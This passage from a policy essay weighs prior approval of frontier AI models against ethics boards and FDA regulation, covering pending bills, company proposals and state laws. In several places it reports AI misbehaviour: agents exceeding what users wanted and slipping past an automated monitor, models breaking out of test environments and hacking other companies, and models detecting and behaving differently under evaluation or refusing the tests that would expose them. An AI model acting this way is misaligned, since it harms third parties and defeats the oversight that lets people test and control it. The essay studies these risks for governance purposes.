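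The 93 per cent approval rate doesn't establish this by itself. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the user refuses 70. A careful user might refuse all ten harmful ones and 60 that were merely unhelpful. A user who refused at random would stop fewer than one of the ten on average, yet have the same approval rate. To tell these users apart, we would need to know which requests were harmful, as we would with an ethics board that refuses almost nothing.

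Other evidence makes habit a likely explanation for at least some of the approvals. Hospital computers warn doctors about potentially dangerous prescriptions, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but a doctor who dismisses irrelevant alerts all day can easily dismiss an important one out of habit.

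People also stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

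Experienced users may therefore be supervising differently, by watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That could be more effective than approving every step, at least for mistakes they can undo. It doesn't help when an action does immediate damage, such as sending money to the wrong account. The comparison is also between different people, and those who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions probably trusted it more to begin with.

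Companies have started to hand routine approvals to software. Anthropic's version uses a second AI model to judge each action and block those that seem dangerous. In the company's tests it blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, but it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic didn't report how many of the same 52 actions human users would have approved, so the test doesn't show whether the software reviews actions better than a tired person does.

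People might pay more attention if agents asked permission less often. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its models took through its developer platform were irreversible. If agents asked only before those actions, a person would see eight requests in every 1,000 actions instead of hundreds. But a model made that estimate from limited information about each action, and an agent may not recognise in advance which actions it can't undo. Ethics boards have the same difficulty when they sort studies by risk.

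## The proposals for AI, compared with ethics boards

A person who approves an agent's actions makes many small decisions, but under rules Congress is considering, a single approval could cover a model that hundreds of millions of people later use.

No such rule is law yet. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bills that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

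### Bills before Congress

Three bills would give the federal government power to stop a frontier model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), they share an outline. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, the government could block dangerous ones, and states could keep stronger laws of their own.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to an ethics board's power, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

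Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before anyone used it, even within the company. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed too dangerous. The regulator could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

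Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, and the other two bills have no Republican sponsors. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office said the bill would include civil penalties and due process for developers. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, routine testing would not begin until the second half of 2028.

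Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, though the government could still block a dangerous model. The July version, which Trahan led with the Republican Jay Obernolte, combined disclosure, independent audits and incident reports with an emergency power. It would also have overridden state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The revision would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

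Other members of Congress want to go further. The Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would require permits for advanced AI work. The legislation Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). An older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in an Energy Department programme. One of its stated purposes was to give Congress test data on which to base later rules.

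Three senators were also negotiating a bill in September that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). That is a stronger right of appeal than American researchers have against an ethics board. But a court case could easily last longer than the model stays competitive, so the government's first decision would often be final in practice.

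The standard for refusal is a weak point. Unless a regulator first published tests and passing scores, it would have as much difficulty deciding whether a model was "too dangerous" as ethics boards have deciding whether risks are "reasonable." Developers have even less guidance now, because the Trump administration's framework is unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls that framework a de facto licensing system. MONITOR would in effect put that system into law, so developers could at least read the rules.

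The timing of review matters as much as the standard. An ethics board reviews an experiment before it begins, but a rule that applies only at release leaves out training and testing, which are the experimental part of building a model. Jacobs complains that companies' models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. A rule about release would not cover a model that does this before release. The SAFE AI Act covers use inside the company, so it handles this risk better than MONITOR, which requires approval before release.

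### What the companies propose

Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested narrower rules. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

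These figures are more precise than anything in the ethics boards' criteria, but "imminent" would be hard to prove, because a test can show that a model is able to help someone build a weapon but not that anyone will soon try. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

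The draft would also let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This would rule out a bonus for passing a model, but a company could still take its next model to a more lenient evaluator, as a drug company can with an independent ethics board.

OpenAI's blueprint would require government testing before release but give the testers no veto. If they missed their deadline, the company could release the system anyway. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the strength of this requirement would depend on whether the testing agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

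The month after the draft leaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would also have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The wait would be two to three times as long as a typical British ethics review, and it would start before internal use, which is when a model could begin to speed up AI research.

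| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Release without approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | Release of unsafe models, and growth in capabilities that is too fast | Discussion draft |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Dangerous models | Before Congress |
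| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | Models posing an imminent, very large risk | Shown privately to lawmakers |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Government testers | Nothing, once the deadline passes | Company proposal |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Risky training | Outline for legislation |

### State laws that don't require permission

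California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers without making them ask permission. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes their laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such state rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

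California nearly adopted something closer to prior approval. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's (2025) analysis of SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and gives the government ways to check their claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains this as a response to a dilemma, since acting too early may lock in rules that don't work and acting too late may leave people exposed. Disclosure can produce evidence for better rules later. Ethics boards, by contrast, gained the power to refuse research before anyone had a way to measure the results.

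### Boards modelled on ethics boards

Some proposals would copy ethics boards more directly. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) bases most of the committee's structure on biosafety committees, which review work with engineered genetic material, and adds features from the committees for human and animal research. This seems a better model than an ethics board alone, because a biosafety committee has to consider people outside the study, whom an escaped microbe could infect.

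Jordan would also match the level of review to the risk. Biosafety committees already do this under the NIH's guidelines. Some experiments need the committee's approval before they start, while others only require the researcher to notify the committee when work begins. AI projects would be harder to sort by risk, because nobody knows exactly what a new model can do until it is trained. If every university and company had its own committee, they would probably disagree as much as ethics boards do.

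The philosopher Reid Blackman argued for boards inside companies in *If Your Company Uses AI, It Needs an Institutional Review Board* (2021). Software can measure bias in a hiring algorithm, for example, but some of the many mathematical definitions of fairness conflict. Blackman therefore wants a panel with varied expertise to judge projects, starting before development. A company board would know the product well and could ask for changes while they were still easy to make. It would also have the same conflict of interest as a university board, and it would face no equivalent of federal inspections unless a law created them. A company board is better suited to a hospital or bank deciding how to use an AI tool than to a frontier developer whose mistakes could harm the whole public.

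Another idea is to review experiments on AI systems for the systems' own sake, in case some can be harmed. A reviewer might look for signs of distress, or let a model refuse a small share of experiments, perhaps 1 per cent. Honest treatment might also make a model with goals of its own more willing to cooperate with people. But a model that was hiding bad intentions could refuse the tests most likely to expose it. Many safety tests also depend on misleading the model about whether a situation is real. Ethics boards sometimes allow deception if researchers explain it afterwards, so their rules are a starting point for reviewing such tests. We can't learn from the boards' record whether AI systems have any welfare to protect.

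### Where AI differs from research on people

The history of ethics boards is a better guide to how reviewers respond to blame, fees and inspections than to how accurately they would judge a frontier model. People in both systems face similar pressures, but they review different things. Some of those differences strengthen the case for AI approval, and others weaken it.

American ethics boards handle many thousands of studies, most of them small. A frontier regulator would have a few very large applicants, so it could study each model for weeks. But with so few results to learn from, it would be slow to detect its errors. If it approved 40 models and none caused a disaster, the true disaster rate for models like these could still be as high as 7 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard. Each applicant would also have far more lawyers and political influence than a university researcher,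 which would make it harder for the regulator to resist capture.

People in a drug trial have usually agreed to take part, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack have not agreed to the risk. This strengthens the argument for outside approval. Critics say that boards overrule willing adults. They have a good point about a dying patient who wants an experimental drug, but it can't justify imposing risks on strangers. The lack of consent also makes the boards' experience less relevant to AI, because boards devote so much of their attention to consent.

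Once a company lets people download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it can't get every copy back, which is a strong argument for review before release. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can switch it off, so limited early access and a power to halt the model may be enough for many risks, though halting it wouldn't recover data already stolen with its help. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.

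Testing gives AI reviewers an advantage over ethics boards, which usually see only a written plan. But even if a model safely handles all 300 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate on such requests could still be about 1 per cent, which would mean up to 10,000 failures in a million requests. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers will look for requests that the testers didn't think of.

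Many of the people who could design better tests work at the AI companies. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private verifiers because adequate tests don't exist yet. It says the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A steady market for verification could attract more people to the field. Until it does, compulsory approvals would either be delayed by a shortage of reviewers or depend on the companies' own experts. This is a reason to build up testing capacity before requiring approval for many models.

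A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported in 2025 that the model sometimes remarked that it thought it was being tested. Drug regulation offers little guidance here, because a drug's effects don't depend on whether it is in a trial. A closer comparison is a researcher who tells an ethics board what its members want to hear. Repeating the same test wouldn't help, since a model that detected it once could do so every time. Reviewers would need to watch models in ordinary use and examine their internal workings. The possibility that a model behaves differently during tests makes approval less reliable and strengthens the case for continuing oversight.

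Finally, models change quickly. If a developer finished a new model every four months, a 90-day review would take up three quarters of the time before the next one. The review would also be out of date if the company then gave the model new tools or further training. A slow, one-off approval therefore suits AI poorly. But the pace of change isn't a reason to leave all review until after release, because harm can spread before an investigation is finished.

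### Drug regulation as a model

Many supporters of AI approval look to the FDA instead of ethics boards. The FDA is closer to what they want in that it requires evidence from experiments before a product goes on sale and has scientists who can assess that evidence.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on this experience in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended review throughout a model's development, with developers responsible for showing that their products are safe. It also proposed compulsory fees to pay for the regulator. Such fees threaten independence less than the fees paid to an independent ethics board, because a company can't take its application to a rival regulator. But they can still make the regulator dependent on the industry's goodwill when the fees are renegotiated.

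The AI Now Institute, an American research group, examined the same history in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It concluded that a regulator has most leverage while a company is waiting to enter the market. Requiring trials has also produced much knowledge about which drugs work. If AI companies had to show that a diagnostic model worked before selling it to hospitals, doctors would benefit from the evidence even if the regulator never refused an application. With general-purpose models, though, the regulator would first have to decide what "working" meant, because people use the same model to write software, plan holidays and look for medical advice.

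Daniel Carpenter, who developed the model of drug approval with Ting, wrote *An FDA for AI?* (2024) with Carson Ezell. They support learning from approval regulation but warn against copying it. A drug is a fairly stable product, but when a model gets new tools or extra training, it may be unclear whether it is still the one the regulator approved. Several companies may each build, adapt and sell part of the final system. Some possible harms are too unfamiliar for anyone to estimate their probability sensibly. Harms may also spread from one user to others, and there is no good equivalent for these of a trial that measures side effects in individual patients.

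This is a strong argument against a single yes-or-no decision on "safety", but a weaker one against approval limited to particular uses or dangers. A regulator could define a test for whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, even though nobody could list every harm the model might do. The difficulty of defining the product also affects the alternatives, since auditors and courts would need to know which version of a model caused an injury.

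Deadlines may also make approvals less safe. In 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data, so the finding is suggestive but not settled. If the effect is real, a 60- or 90-day limit for AI review could encourage reviewers to approve doubtful models on the last day.

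### Capture and the value of delay

David Sacks, who had criticized the government's earlier 90-day plan, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that large companies ask for costly rules to keep smaller rivals out. A $5 million review would hardly matter to a company that spends billions on training, but it could ruin a start-up with $20 million.

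This is a good reason to exempt small developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. Training a frontier model is so expensive that the review fee would be a small part of the total cost for most companies that can afford it. Delay would hurt a new competitor more than an established company, which can keep selling its old model while it waits.

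Sacks's argument doesn't show that the public would be safer without review, because a rule can protect the public and also benefit the company that proposed it. Hashim, by contrast, thinks Anthropic's business interests led it to propose a rule that is too weak in its October draft. Both complaints support letting someone other than the companies write the rules. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards, with compulsory independent audits.

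Delaying the release of an AI system could sometimes do good, whereas the usual objection to ethics boards is that delay does harm. If a new model can find software flaws faster than engineers can fix them, a few more weeks before release may give the engineers time to catch up. D, the cost of review and delay in the earlier break-even condition, would then be negative.

The benefit of waiting depends on what people do with the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model would bring $20 million of benefits a day, and that the disaster it might cause would do $100 billion of damage. A day's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the disaster by at least 0.02 percentage points, since 0.02 per cent of $100 billion is $20 million. A 90-day wait would need to lower it by 1.8 points. Engineers fixing a known weakness could easily achieve that, but if nobody was doing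 safety work, the wait would only postpone the danger.

Delay also achieves less if other developers carry on. Amodei's proposed wait would apply to all the American companies it covered, which reduces the disadvantage of being careful, but it would not bind companies abroad. If a foreign competitor could release a similar model a month later, most of a three-month delay would lose its value, and the country that waited would give up some influence over how people use the technology. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have good reason to want international agreement, though a shorter wait could still help defenders prepare.

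### Alternatives to prior approval

Other ways to control AI also miss dangers and burden harmless systems. The table roughly compares these approaches using the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful, with the same reviewer and costs. For review above a risk threshold, it assumes that the riskiest tenth of proposals contains 15 of the 20 harmful ones.

| Which proposals the reviewer examines | Reviews | Harmful ones stopped | Harmless ones stopped | Harm per harmful proposal needed to break even |
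|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 12 | 98 | 247 |
| A random tenth | 100 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 247 |
| The riskiest tenth | 100 | 9 | 8.5 | 30 |

Reviewing only the riskiest tenth of proposals catches three quarters as many harmful ones as reviewing everything, for about a tenth of the cost. Reviewing the other 900 would stop only three more harmful proposals, each of which would have to do nearly 900 units of harm to justify the extra cost. This advantage depends entirely on sorting proposals by risk. If the "riskiest" tenth were no more dangerous than the rest, reviewing it would work no better than reviewing a random tenth. Ethics boards often disagree about how risky a study is, and a threshold based on a developer's revenue or computing power is easy to apply but may miss a small, dangerous model.

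Random audits look poor in the table because they examine so few proposals, but they can also deter bad behaviour if the penalty is large enough. If a company has a one-in-ten chance of being audited, and the auditor finds 60 per cent of serious breaches, a company that commits one has a 6 per cent chance of being caught. If the breach saved it $10 million, the fine would have to exceed about $167 million to outweigh the expected gain. New York's maximum for a first violation would be far too low on these figures, though a company would also worry about its reputation. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator could audit them all every year, as Illinois plans to require.

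Under notification with a waiting period, which the FDA uses for new drug trials, an applicant can proceed unless the regulator objects before the period ends. The main difference from prior approval is that when reviewers fall behind, applicants can go ahead instead of being held up. Notification therefore suits models whose harms people can correct. For a release that might be irreversible, a regulator should at least be able to pause the waiting period when a company has withheld test results or the tests raise a serious concern.

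Incident reporting can't prevent the first injury, but it may do better than approval against harms that build up over repeated incidents. If each of the 20 harmful systems would cause ten equal incidents, and the regulator withdraws each system after its second, reporting prevents 80% of the damage. That is equivalent to stopping 16 harmful systems, compared with 12 under full review. Reporting doesn't help if the first incident is a catastrophe, and it helps little if nobody notices the harm or connects it with the system.

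Reports are more useful if they include near misses, since these are more common than disasters. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an event could count as a "critical safety incident" under the earlier federal draft without causing actual harm, unlike under the state laws. But definitions can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a cyber reporting law, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident under it. A related proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the Commerce Department's testing centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Congressman George Whitesides.

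The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, because they would have to pay for the damage. It could also make companies less focused on paperwork than ethics boards are, if courts asked whether a company had acted safely and not just whether it had kept the right records.

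But a victim has to show what caused the injury, which the families in the SUPPORT case couldn't do. Liability is also weakest for the largest disasters. A company that could pay at most $20 billion has no more financial reason to avoid $100 billion of damage than $20 billion. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the insurer's limit, and no payment could reverse a permanent loss. Prior approval is therefore easiest to defend for the few systems that might do more damage than anyone could repair or pay for, as long as tests can identify at least some of them beforehand.
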